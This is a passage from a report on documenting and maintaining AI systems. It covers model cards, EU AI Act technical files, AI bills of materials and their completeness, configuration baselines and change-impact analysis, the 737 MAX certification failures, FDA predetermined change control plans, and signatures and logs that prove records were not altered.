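The two oldest formats date from 2018. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, based on the sheets that come with electronic components, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards. A datasheet answers set questions about why people made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and who maintains it. A model card is a short document on a model's purpose, test results and limits. It breaks the results down by group, so readers can see whether the model works badly for some people even when its average result is good.

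*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), a set of documentation templates for EU law, describes an online clothing shop that wanted to estimate customers' body measurements from phone photos. To check the system for unfairness, the shop had people label the skin tones in real customer images. The documentation for that dataset shows that most of the customers had light skin, so a later developer can see that a good overall result may reveal little about how well the system works for customers with darker skin.

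The shop also used a model that extracts a customer's silhouette from a photo. According to its documentation, the model worked well regardless of gender and skin tone but slightly worse for some body shapes. Even for those shapes, its average error was smaller than that of a trained person taking measurements. Lucaj and colleagues still recommend testing the complete system on different body shapes, because small errors can grow as they pass from one component to the next. A model card cannot contain the result of that test, because its author may not know which systems will use the model.

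System cards, such as those OpenAI has published for GPT-4o and GPT-5, cover the whole service. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) finds that these cards mostly describe risks and mitigations and rarely include evidence that a reader's own software could check. The paper makes the same criticism of model cards and datasheets.

### The technical file in EU law

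The EU's AI Act makes some of this documentation a legal duty for providers, which are roughly the companies that develop AI systems and market them under their own names. Article 11 requires a provider to write a technical file before it puts a high-risk system on the market, and to keep the file up to date. The file must give national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that governments designate to assess products) enough information to judge whether the system complies.

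The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of a technical file in nine points. They include the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and the origin of the training data. The provider must supply test logs and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The provider must also describe foreseeable unintended outcomes, changes to the system over its life, and the plan for monitoring it after sale.

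An Annex IV file contains far more than a model card. A model card can give only an accuracy figure, while an Annex IV file must also describe the test data and explain why the chosen metrics suit the system. An assessor should be able to tell from the file whether the robot's developers tested it only on staff volunteers.

Annex IV does not, however, require an assurance case, so a provider could supply every item and leave the assessor to work out whether the tests cover the hazards. Annex IV also does not require the provider to state when each piece of evidence lapses, although it does cover changes the provider has planned in advance.

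Most providers have some time left to prepare. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, the EU published an amendment to the Act on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two starting dates for the high-risk duties, including the technical file:

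- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

If EU law treated the hospital robot as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the 2028 date would apply, and its developers would write a single file covering both the AI Act and the medical device rules. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up and notified bodies have to accept.

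Annex XI covers general-purpose models, which other companies build into many different products. It requires the provider to document the model's architecture and size, its training process, the type and origin of its data, the computing power used in training, and its known or estimated energy consumption. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, the file must also describe evaluations and their results, and any adversarial testing. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the July amendment did not postpone them.

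A hospital robot that contains a general-purpose model could therefore have two technical files, written by different companies. The model's developer knows how it trained the model but may know nothing about the ward where the robot is used. Neither file is written mainly for the hospital, which has to deal with the consequences of using the robot.

### How a machine-readable inventory works

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of an AI system's models, datasets, software and suppliers. Manufacturers have long used bills of materials to list the parts of their products. Programmers adapted the idea as the software bill of materials (SBOM), and the AI version adds models and data.

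The inventory describes each component and the relationships between components, such as which dataset a model was trained on. A program can follow these relationships in either direction. If someone discovers that a dataset contains stolen medical images, a hospital's software can find every model trained on it, and then every device running one of those models. Doing this by reading model cards would take far longer.

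One widely used standard is SPDX (Software Package Data Exchange), which the Linux Foundation maintains. Version 3.0, released on 16 April 2024, has optional sets of fields called profiles, including one for AI models and one for datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group developed these two profiles over 82 open meetings with 92 participants. The group considered 103 possible fields and chose 20 for models, five of them compulsory, and 18 for datasets, six of them compulsory. It kept the number of compulsory fields small to encourage projects to adopt the standard.

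An entry for the robot's patient-recognition model might look like this. The contents are invented, and the format is simplified from SPDX 3.0.

```
{
  "type": "AIPackage",
  "name": "patient-recognition",
  "packageVersion": "2.4",
  "suppliedBy": "Example Robotics",
  "typeOfModel": "neural network",
  "informationAboutApplication": "Confirms identity before a measurement",
  "limitation": "Not tested in isolation rooms",
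  "safetyRiskAssessment": "high",
  "sha256": "9f2c...71e0"
},
{
  "type": "Relationship",
  "from": "patient-recognition",
  "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
  "to": "ward-images-2025"
}
```

The line beginning "sha256" contains a hash, a short code calculated from the model file. Changing even one byte of the file produces a different hash, so the hospital can check that the model on its robot is the one in the inventory. The second part of the entry links the model to its training data, which would have its own entry.

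The main alternative is CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* reports that organisations tend to prefer SPDX for tracking licences and origins, and CycloneDX for managing security vulnerabilities. Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), in *AIGen*, describe CycloneDX as a format for documenting model cards, training parameters and data origins. But Nathanson and colleagues compared version 1.6 with their own list of security fields and found little overlap. The two accounts are compatible, because a format can have room for a model card but no field for, say, a log of unsafe model files that a program refused to load.

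Both standards leave suppliers a lot of freedom over how much to fill in. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of 50 minimum elements for an AI inventory, grouped into seven clusters. The cybersecurity agencies of all seven countries issued it jointly, in collaboration with the European Commission.

| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the inventory, when, with which tool, and at what stage of development |
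| System-level properties | 9 | Components, data flows, intended application |
| Models | 13 | Version, producer, hash, training methods, known limitations |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, labelling, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software; a link to a hardware inventory |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to attack; uptime and response time |

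The list is voluntary, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warns in its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that the list will probably change as AI does. It supplements the elements of an ordinary software inventory. The latest international guidance on those elements is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

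Under one of the G7 group's better rules, an inventory's author who cannot find out a component's version or hash should enter it as unknown. This marks the gap as known, like the "none" entries in the register of privacy claims.

The examples in the performance cluster are measures such as uptime, latency and robustness against manipulation. None concerns how often the system is wrong, so a robot that never crashed but regularly confused two patients could score very well on them. The group also considered an element for how much a system decides on its own, but left it out for now, partly because some countries may cover this through safety rules.

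### Why a parts list is not evidence of safety

An inventory can support a claim about which components a system contains, but not about their quality. It is useful when someone finds a flaw in one of those components. The G7 group accepts that an inventory alone is "not sufficient" even for security, and wants organisations to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security bulletins.

Nathanson and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, first designed a very thorough AI inventory with ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations. They completed it but still did not understand the model's security. Many entries relied on statements by the publisher that outsiders could not verify, and filling in the forms by hand took too much work to continue on a large scale.

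The team then tried the inventory on their laboratory's internal AI platform, completing it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that Meta had not published. Others were of little use to the people running the platform, who control the servers and the updates but have no access to the training data. They concluded that a parts list cannot show how the parts interact to create a weakness.

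Similarly, even a correct inventory of the hospital robot's camera, recognition model and scheduling software would not show whether one wrong schedule entry could defeat all the robot's identity checks at once.

For their third attempt, Nathanson and colleagues replaced most of the description with tests. Their AI Risk Scanning framework has 41 fields in five categories, each tied to a known kind of attack on a model, and a program generates evidence by examining the model itself. They tried it on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. In one trial, the program rejected a model file in a format that can carry hidden malicious code. In another, they changed a single byte of the model, and the program detected that the hash no longer matched.

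The demonstrations are modest because the team staged both attacks and knew what the program should catch. The framework also examines only the model, not the system around it, and its developers treat some results as warnings to investigate, not as proof. Still, an engineer who was not there can assess a claim that the program blocked a particular file if the log is attached, unlike a general assurance that the publisher takes security seriously.

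### What 97,940 inventories contained

Most developers who build on other people's models get them from public collections such as Hugging Face, one of the largest. To measure how much documentation is available there, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected records of 2,942,466 public models for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They then ran an OWASP tool on the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The tool gathers whatever information it can find about a model, writes an inventory in CycloneDX format, and scores the inventory for completeness.

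The score has five categories. For each one, the tool divides the number of fields present by the total number of fields and multiplies the result by the category's weight:

category score = (fields present / total fields) × weight

final score = (sum of the category scores) × penalty factor

The penalty factor is 1 if few "critical" or "important" fields are missing. Two or three missing "critical" fields reduce the score by 10%, and four or more reduce it by 20%. Five or more missing "important" fields take off another 5%.

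| Category | Weight | Mean completeness | Mean points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100.00% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.0 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

The points add up to about 57.0, but the mean final score was 54.31 out of 100. A 5% penalty on nearly every inventory would account for roughly this difference. No model scored below 46.60 or above 68.70.

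The mean score of 54 overstates how complete the documentation is. The required fields include the name of the inventory format, its version and a serial number. These describe the inventory file, and the tool fills them in itself, so a model gets 20 points even if its developer has written nothing. A model with an empty model card could in principle score 70 before penalties.

The model-card fields, which are more informative about the models, were mostly empty. Only 39.35% of the inventories named a dataset, 16.74% included technical limitations, and 9.76% had a safety risk assessment. Almost every inventory had a model description, but all except 211 of these descriptions were placeholder text.

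Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. None of the 97,940 inventories had an entry for intended use, ethical considerations or test metrics. Stating the intended use is one of the main purposes of a model card, so it seems much more likely that the tool failed to recognise the information than that every developer left it out. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The 19.51% therefore depends on both what developers wrote and what the tool extracted, and the model cards themselves may be better than that.

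Even a tool that counted completed fields perfectly would not measure whether their contents are specific, true or relevant to a particular use. In the limitations field, "may make mistakes" would earn the same credit as "fails on patients wearing oxygen masks", and so would a false statement. A hospital and a games company would get the same score for the same model, even though they would use it differently.

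A completeness score also cannot show which version of a model the documentation describes. Many of the 269 top-scoring models were compressed or redistributed copies of well-known ones. Compression can alter a model's behaviour, so if someone copies the original's test results into the new model card, the fields will be filled in but the results may not apply to the compressed model.

In the study, models that cited both a research paper and a dataset were more likely to list technical limitations (49.04%) than models that cited neither (7.16%). Among models with both a paper and a dataset, however, those with a licence were less likely to list limitations (37.02%) than those without one (83.62%). Shared templates could produce this pattern, in which case the presence of a limitations field would be little evidence of its author's care.

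### Whether readers decide differently

A completed document is useful only if someone acts on it. In 2024, Amy Winecoff and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and 22 empirical studies of their use. They identified several ways documentation could help, such as informing people about risks, helping teams work together and prompting developers to think about ethics. But the studies found that developers often lacked the time or incentive to write it, that it fitted badly into their normal work, and that people who noticed an ethical problem were not always in a position to do anything about it. The evidence is mixed, and better forms won't remove the last of these obstacles.

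The evaluation of the TechOps templates is more recent but does not settle the question. Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 people, mostly researchers and developers in industry, along with two legal researchers. They found some interviewees through other participants' contacts, and revised the templates in response to the comments.

Eight of the 15 participants worried about having to enter the same information in several documents. Seven thought the templates could overwhelm someone responsible for only one task. Five found them easier to follow from a technical point of view than existing formats such as datasheets. Thirteen did not know what documentation the AI Act required, and the two who did were the legal researchers.

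These interviews are good evidence about what annoys people who have to fill in a form, but they don't provide much evidence that the form works. The interviewers had designed the templates, which may have encouraged polite answers. No comparison group used another format, and nobody measured whether readers of the finished documents made better decisions. Lucaj and colleagues write that readers can "easily" find the skewed skin tones and the body-shape problem in their examples, but they did not test this on readers who had not been told to look for them.

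Rajbahadur and colleagues avoided one of these problems when developing their SPDX profiles by asking ten practitioners outside the working group what information they needed, without showing them the proposed fields. The standard covered nearly everything the practitioners wanted except details of configuration and deployment, which the group had postponed to a later version. One data scientist said he looked for the licence, the training data, the groups of people it covered, any biases, and how the developers had tested the model. However, people who say they want information don't necessarily use it when they have a deadline.

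A large multinational software company also tried the SPDX fields on its paperwork between June and September 2024. The fields could supply every item on the company's internal ethics and legal checklists and 60% of the fields in its existing model cards. For models from other companies, programs could fill in 40% of the inventory automatically. The trial shows that the format can hold the information and could save some manual entry, but not that it changed the legal department's conclusions.

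Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by giving two groups of hospital engineers the same robot to assess, one group with a model card and the other with a fuller technical file. Both documents would contain a planted flaw, such as only 600 of 30,000 trials having taken place at night. The researchers would then count how many engineers in each group noticed the flaw and how many refused to approve the robot for night shifts because of it. They could also record how long each group took, because the flaw might be harder to find in a long file than in a short one.

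### Standard forms or tailored ones

The case for a standard format is strongest when software has to read the information. A hospital with equipment from 50 suppliers can search for a vulnerable component in seconds if all the suppliers name and identify it in the same way. If each supplier describes its components in free-form prose, someone has to read 50 documents. A fixed list of fields also makes omissions easier to spot, although a completed field may still contain a poor answer.

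Tailoring makes more sense for information that depends on how the system is used. The hospital needs to know how the robot performs at night and on patients with oxygen masks. A bank buying a credit-scoring model needs different information, and a form covering both sets of questions would be mostly blank for either buyer. Lucaj and colleagues say their templates do not fit every field and encourage organisations to adapt them. Five of their interviewees wanted the templates to adjust automatically to the task and intended use.

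Documentation should also suit the reader's job. After their second pilot, Nathanson and colleagues recommended separate forms for developers and for the organisations that run a model, so that neither group has to answer questions about things it cannot see. Lucaj and colleagues instead use separate templates for data, models and complete applications. The application's documentation refers to the model and dataset documentation instead of copying it, which should also reduce the duplication that many interviewees disliked.

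A sensible compromise is to standardise how components are identified and tailor claims about what the system can do to each setting. Versions, hashes, suppliers and licences mean much the same in a bank as in a hospital, but the meaning of limits and test results depends on where the system is used, so people who know the setting should decide what to record about them. SPDX already works roughly like this, with a few compulsory fields and many optional ones, though suppliers can leave almost all the optional ones empty.

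### The charge of box-ticking

Critics of documentation requirements say that people fill in forms to satisfy whoever checks them, and that the finished form then reassures everyone. The Hugging Face results partly support this criticism, because a check that only looked for a description would have passed nearly all the placeholder text. The Nimrod safety case shows how dangerous it can be to trust such a document.

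A common reply is that writing documentation improves the system even if nobody reads it. A developer who has to list unsuitable uses may think of one for the first time. This is plausible, but the TechOps interviews only partly support it. Two of the developers could not see why they should record hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns, until the interviewers explained that in finance, for instance, these settings can help show whether a model is likely to be biased. Lucaj and colleagues later added written explanations to the templates, which may well help, but they have not tested whether developers learn as much from these as from an interviewer.

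Another response is to automate the form-filling, which leaves people more time for the parts that need judgement. Pepe and colleagues built a tool that collects information from a project's files and uses a language model to write the text fields of an SPDX inventory. They rated 59% of the 124 fields it produced for eight open-source projects as perfect and another 32% as good. The tool was reliable for settings and metrics, which it could copy from a database. It did worse on descriptions, where it sometimes invented details, and on limitations, because the project's files often lacked the necessary information.

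The last result is a reason for caution about combining the two replies. If a language model writes the limitations field, the developer no longer has to think about the limitations, and the exercise loses its main benefit. A model can write a fluent paragraph about lighting conditions and still omit that the night nurses on one ward dim the lamps. It seems better to automate the version numbers and hashes, and to leave the limitations blank until someone who knows the ward writes them.

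Nathanson and colleagues make the most practical suggestion, which is to accompany every question with the reason for asking it, an example of a good answer, and an instruction telling the reviewer what to do with the answer. If nobody can write that instruction, the question probably doesn't belong on the form. For the robot's limitations field, the instruction might be, "If the supplier has not tested isolation rooms, keep the robot out of them."

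## Keeping records true to a changing system

A technical file describes a system as it was on a particular date. Suppliers then release new models, hospitals replace cameras, and wards move to other floors. Whoever keeps the file has to know which system each piece of evidence describes and, after every change, work out which evidence still applies.

### What a configuration baseline contains

A configuration baseline has to include anything that could alter a test result if changed. For an AI-enabled system, that includes much more than the software. The entries below are invented and assume that the hospital robot also has a language model that turns a nurse's spoken request into a scheduled visit.

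| Item | Entry for the robot (invented) | How to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Patient-recognition model 2.4 | Hash of the file |
| Data | Training images; recordings of the test visits | Hash of every file, and of the list of files |
| Prompts | The instructions given to the language model | Hash of the full text |
| Tools | Scheduling system; medical-records interface | Version numbers and a list of permitted actions |
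| Thresholds | Accept a match at a score of 0.93 or more | The value, in a hashed settings file |
| Hardware | Camera and processor | Part number, serial number, built-in software version |
| Operating site | Two general wards | Map version and a dated description of layout, lighting and shifts |

People assign version numbers, so two different files can carry the same one. A hash identifies a file more reliably, but it doesn't show which of two files is newer, or whether they differ by one corrected spelling mistake or a complete rewrite. A record therefore needs both a version number, so that people can follow the changes, and a hash, so that they can check they have the right file.

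The team can list every item in one file, with its hash or serial number, and then hash that file. This final hash identifies the whole baseline, so a test record needs to cite only that. The robot can also recalculate the hashes whenever it starts and halt if one has changed. This check won't detect changes to physical items, such as a scratched camera lens, because a serial number only shows which camera is on the robot.

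Changing the hardware can change a system's decisions even when the weights stay the same. Different processors can add long lists of numbers in different orders and round them differently, so the same model might score a face at 0.9301 on one machine and 0.9299 on another. With a threshold of 0.93, the robot would accept the patient only on the first machine.

The training data belongs in the baseline even though editing the stored images after training doesn't change the robot's behaviour on the ward, which by then depends on the weights. The data is needed to check claims about the data itself, such as the claim that no test visit also appeared in the training set. Nobody can check that claim later without the exact lists of visits in both sets.

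An AI bill of materials can supply much of the baseline. As Pepe and colleagues describe it, the inventory covers models, data, the training pipeline's configuration and the software environment in which the model runs. The team should start it when planning the system and continue it into production. It is unlikely to describe the ward, so the hospital has to add that description.

A safeguard's strength can depend on the system's configuration. Kotevska and colleagues give the example of secure aggregation, which lets a server see only the combined contributions of the institutions training a model. If two of three hospitals collude, they can subtract their own contributions from the total to obtain the third hospital's. The number of participants is therefore part of the baseline configuration, although it does not appear in any model file.

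### Models that a supplier can change remotely

If the robot's language model runs on another company's servers, the hospital never receives the weights and can't hash them. The supplier could replace the model, change the hidden instructions it adds to every request, or tighten a filter that blocks some requests. The model's name in the hospital's records could still stay the same.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. A summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), reports that the agency asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to other companies' models. For device changes in general, the agency is considering controls that range from a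 note in the manufacturer's own quality records to official authorisation before the change takes effect. A manufacturer can't promise to get authorisation first if its supplier won't hold the change until then. The discussion paper sets no policy, and the comment period ended on 19 October.

The most useful protection is a contract that requires the supplier to keep a dated version of the model available and give notice before retiring it. The manufacturer can then test the replacement while the old version is still running. The contract should also cover the filters and hidden instructions, since the supplier could change these without changing the weights.

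If the supplier won't agree to this, the manufacturer can still record the model identifier that the service returns, the time, the full prompt, the settings and the reply. It can also send a fixed set of test requests every day. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, a commentary by the consultancy Innolitics, the discussion paper contains a similar idea, in which the manufacturer uses the tests done before approval as the baseline and repeats them on the modified device.

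Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that generative tools can respond differently to similar prompts, so one changed answer proves little. The manufacturer has to compare error rates, but the tests will still miss rare faults. By the earlier arithmetic for the robot's error-free trial, an update that causes errors in 1 request in 100 will go undetected in 300 independent test requests about 5% of the time. If it causes errors in 1 in 10,000, it will go undetected about 97% of the time. Repeating the same 300 requests adds little because they cover the same situations.

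Daily tests can therefore reveal a drastic change, but they can't support a claim as strict as the robot's limit of 1 misfiled measurement in 10,000. It seems safer to design the robot so that this claim doesn't depend on the hosted model. The robot could show the nurse the patient's name and room, and wait for confirmation before adding the visit to its schedule. The confirmation step would need testing too, because a nurse who has confirmed hundreds of correct entries may stop reading them.

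### Working out what a change affects

The change management part of MITRE's plan depends on what engineers call change-impact analysis. A team that has recorded its dependencies can do most of it mechanically:

1. For each piece of evidence, list everything it depends on, including assumptions and features of the site.
2. Mark the item that is changing. Then mark anything that someone built from it or tuned to it, and anything it could disturb, such as a shared processor. Repeat this for each newly marked item until there is nothing left to mark.
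3. Find every piece of evidence that depends on a marked item, and follow the links up to the claims it supports.
4. Classify each piece of evidence. If it depends on no marked item, it is still valid. If it measured how a marked item behaves, the team has to redo it. Anything else goes to a named engineer for review.
5. Record the classifications and the reasons for them, and give the new configuration a new baseline code.

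Suppose the supplier replaces version 2.4 of the robot's patient-recognition model with version 2.5. The team marks the model and the matching threshold, which engineers tuned to the old model's scores. It also marks the load on the processor that the recognition software shares with the vital-sign software. The details in this example are invented.

| Evidence (invented) | What it depends on | Classification |
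|---|---|---|
| Identification trial of 30,000 visits | Recognition model, threshold, camera, records interface | Redo |
| Analysis of independent failures | Each identity check using a separate source of information | Review |
| Vital-sign accuracy test | Camera, measurement software, shared processor | Review |
| Test of how often the robot gets lost | Separate navigation computer, ward map, positioning system | Still valid |
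| Staff-training record | Procedures, screens, rules for reporting errors | Still valid |

The trial measured the old model's decisions, so it provides no direct evidence about the new one. The claim about misfiled measurements loses its main support, and so does the higher-level claim that the robot is safe enough for the ward. The hospital should keep version 2.4 running until it has new evidence.

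The analysis of independent failures needs more thought, because an engineer has to find out what information the new model uses before deciding whether the analysis still holds. Take the earlier example of three independent checks, which each fail once in 100 visits and all fail together once in a million. The old model used only the patient's face, but the new one may also have learned to use the name on the wristband, which another check scans. If a wrong wristband now defeats both checks, the combined failure rate rises to 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher and leaves no margin below the claimed limit.

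The staff-training record remains valid because the nurses' procedures and screens have not changed. If version 2.5 had come with a new warning message, the team would have marked the screens too, and the training record would have gone to review.

Repeating the trial takes 60 days at 500 supervised visits a day, which gives everyone a reason to call the update minor. If the team kept the recordings from the first trial, it can run the new model on them in much less time. This is a fair test of the recognition step if the developers didn't train or adjust the new model on those visits. The recordings can't show what happens when the new model's behaviour changes what the robot sees, for example if the robot now asks patients to turn their heads, so a short trial on the ward would have to cover that.

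The analysis can go wrong if the list of dependencies is incomplete or too broad. If nobody recorded that two programs share a processor, the analysis would mark the vital-sign test "still valid" and nobody would look at it again. If the list says every test depends on "the robot software", each update invalidates every test result, and people will soon start to overrule the analysis. A team can check its list by seeing whether the links would have led to the affected evidence for a few past changes that caused unexpected faults.

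### The Boeing 737 MAX

Official investigations of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which did not involve AI, have documented what can happen when a design changes and its safety analysis doesn't keep up. The airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor reading caused a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

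Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only if the aircraft had both a high angle to the oncoming air and a high g-force, and it could move the horizontal tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single sensor's reading could now activate MCAS.

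The US Department of Transportation's inspector general published a timeline of the certification in June 2020. According to the timeline, Boeing did not send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) any certification documents describing the extension to low speeds. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for approving pilot training told the inspector general that they did not.

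The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not consistently updated the system safety assessment and the hazard assessment as MCAS changed. Both assessments depended on what activated MCAS and how far it could move the tail. If an impact analysis had listed those dependencies, a change to either one would have prompted engineers to review the assessments and send the new versions to the people relying on them.

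Updating the documents would not have fixed a gap in Boeing's simulator tests of how pilots would handle an unwanted MCAS activation. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that these tests moved the tail surface without simulating the sensor fault that might cause the movement. In the accidents, the same fault also shook the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to deal with several alarms at once. An engineer could have linked the tests to the right version of MCAS and still missed this omission.

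The US House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, describes the opposite mismatch on the 737 MAX. The aircraft was supposed to have an alert that told pilots when its two angle sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet because the software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing's engineers discovered this in 2017, but the company did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

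Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including reliance on one sensor, wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, and a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Outdated paperwork therefore cannot be called the cause of the accident, but it did deny people outside the design team a chance to question a much more powerful function before aircraft with it carried passengers.

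### Changes agreed in advance

Regulators can't reassess a medical device from the beginning every time its manufacturer retrains a model, but they don't want manufacturers to make important changes unsupervised. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which describes its intended changes, in its application to sell the device. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application.

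The guidance now in force is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It replaced a version from December 2024 and, like other guidance from the agency, it recommends and does not bind. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update.
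- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Regulators from several countries have since agreed on a similar structure for all medical device software, with or without AI. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), limits planned changes to those that keep the device within its original intended use. It recommends linking each change to the tests that will check it. The pass criteria should be quantitative and clinically meaningful, and the manufacturer must set them beforehand. The manufacturer records any update that fails and has a way to stop it from reaching patients.

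A hypothetical plan for the robot might let its supplier retrain the recognition model twice a year on new images from general adult wards. Each new model would have to identify every patient correctly in 30,000 recorded visits that its developers had never used. The plan would not cover using the robot to diagnose fevers, because that is a different purpose.

If the supplier may adjust a failed model and test it again on the same recordings, it will eventually produce a model that suits those recordings. The plan should therefore require fresh recordings after a failure or limit the number of attempts. Small losses can also add up. If the plan lets each version recognise 0.2 percentage points fewer patients than the version before it, the robot could be 2 points worse after ten updates, even though every update passed. IMDRF wants the changed software to keep meeting the performance requirements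 of the authorised version, which prevents this. It also wants manufacturers to assess their changes together as well as one by one.

Plans can also allow different changes at different hospitals. This makes sense for a robot that has to learn the layout of each ward, but each hospital then has its own baseline, and a test at one may show little about the robot at another.

The plan itself needs version control. IMDRF expects most revisions to an authorised plan to require new authorisation, although some countries may allow minor ones without it. In the United States, an authorised plan counts as a "technological characteristic" of the device, according to FDA slides on the guidance. The plan's version therefore belongs in the baseline along with the camera and the model.

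One example is MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, which outlines parts of the body on medical scans to help staff plan radiotherapy. GE HealthCare (2026) announced in June that the software's clearance included a PCCP. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to GE HealthCare's AI-Enabled Auto-Contouring Software* (2026), the plan provides for updates that extend the software to more parts of the body and more types of scan. Those are substantial changes, since a model that outlines one organ well may do badly on another. The updates don't require a new application, so the tests in the plan have to be good enough to make up for that.

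The FDA's public database has a field showing whether a device has an authorised plan. For another GE radiology product, cleared in January 2026, the entry is "No". The field doesn't show what the manufacturer may change, so a hospital should ask for the list of modifications before buying. Medtech Insight's *Global 'Essential Principles' Of Safety And Performance* reports that around 107 devices have been authorised with such plans. This is evidence that manufacturers find the plans useful, but not that the resulting updates have been safe.

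### Proving that nobody has altered a record

All these methods assume that the stored records are the ones people originally wrote. Somebody could change a test result afterwards, by accident or on purpose, or attach it to the wrong model. Cryptography can make this much harder.

| Method | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key signed exactly this record | That the record is true, or that nobody stole the key |
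| Build attestation | A particular build system reported making this model from these data and settings | That the data were suitable, or that the build system was honest |
| Append-only log | Nobody has changed or removed an entry since an outsider last saved a copy of the log's hash | That people entered everything they should have |
| Hardware-backed proof | A genuine chip reported running this exact program | That the program was correct, or that its inputs were real |

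The tester signs the record's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes the result from one error to none, the check fails. A build attestation is a signed statement that a computer produces automatically while it trains a model or assembles software. It links the finished file to the hashes of everything that went into it, so people can use it to trace which data produced which model.

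In the simplest kind of append-only log, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and hᵢ is the hash stored with entry number i. Changing entry 5 changes h₅, which changes h₆ and every later hash. The log's owner could still rewrite entry 5 and recalculate everything after it, so an outsider has to hold a copy of a recent hash. For the robot, the hospital could save the latest hash from the supplier's log every night.

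Hardware-backed proofs rely on a secret key that the manufacturer installed in a chip. As software loads, the chip measures it and signs the result with that key, so the hospital has to trust the chip's manufacturer rather than whoever runs the computer. The hardware can also hide data from the computer's operator during a calculation but, as Kotevska and colleagues point out, it does not limit what the trained model may reveal afterwards.

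Researchers have built several tools of this kind. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which signs an AI bill of materials while a model is training, and Atlas, which combines protected hardware with public logs. Laminator produces documents about a model's properties that readers can verify through hardware. AICert links the training settings, dataset hashes and model outputs in a single hardware-backed proof. Pepe and colleagues cite work showing that signed inventories add negligible overhead to training, so the extra computation is a weak reason to leave them out.

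Signatures, logs and chip-based proofs show where a record came from and whether anyone has changed it, but only better tests can show whether it was right. Suppose a wrong wristband has misled both the robot and the nurse checking it. The tester honestly records a success and signs it, a log preserves the record, and the robot's chip proves that the approved model was running. Every cryptographic check passes, even though the measurement is in the wrong patient's file.

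Logs can also make some kinds of selective reporting harder. If testers log their pass criteria before a trial begins, they can't quietly relax the criteria afterwards. If they also have to log the start of every trial, an outsider can ask about any that have no reported results. A team could still run secret trials, but this would be harder with a robot that signs and logs each of its own runs.

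For a single hospital and its supplier, hashes and ordinary signatures are probably enough. They are inexpensive and catch the most likely problem, which is somebody attaching a genuine result to the wrong version. Hardware-backed proofs are more useful when the parties have reasons to distrust each other, as when competing companies train a model together.

### How long to keep records, and who should see them

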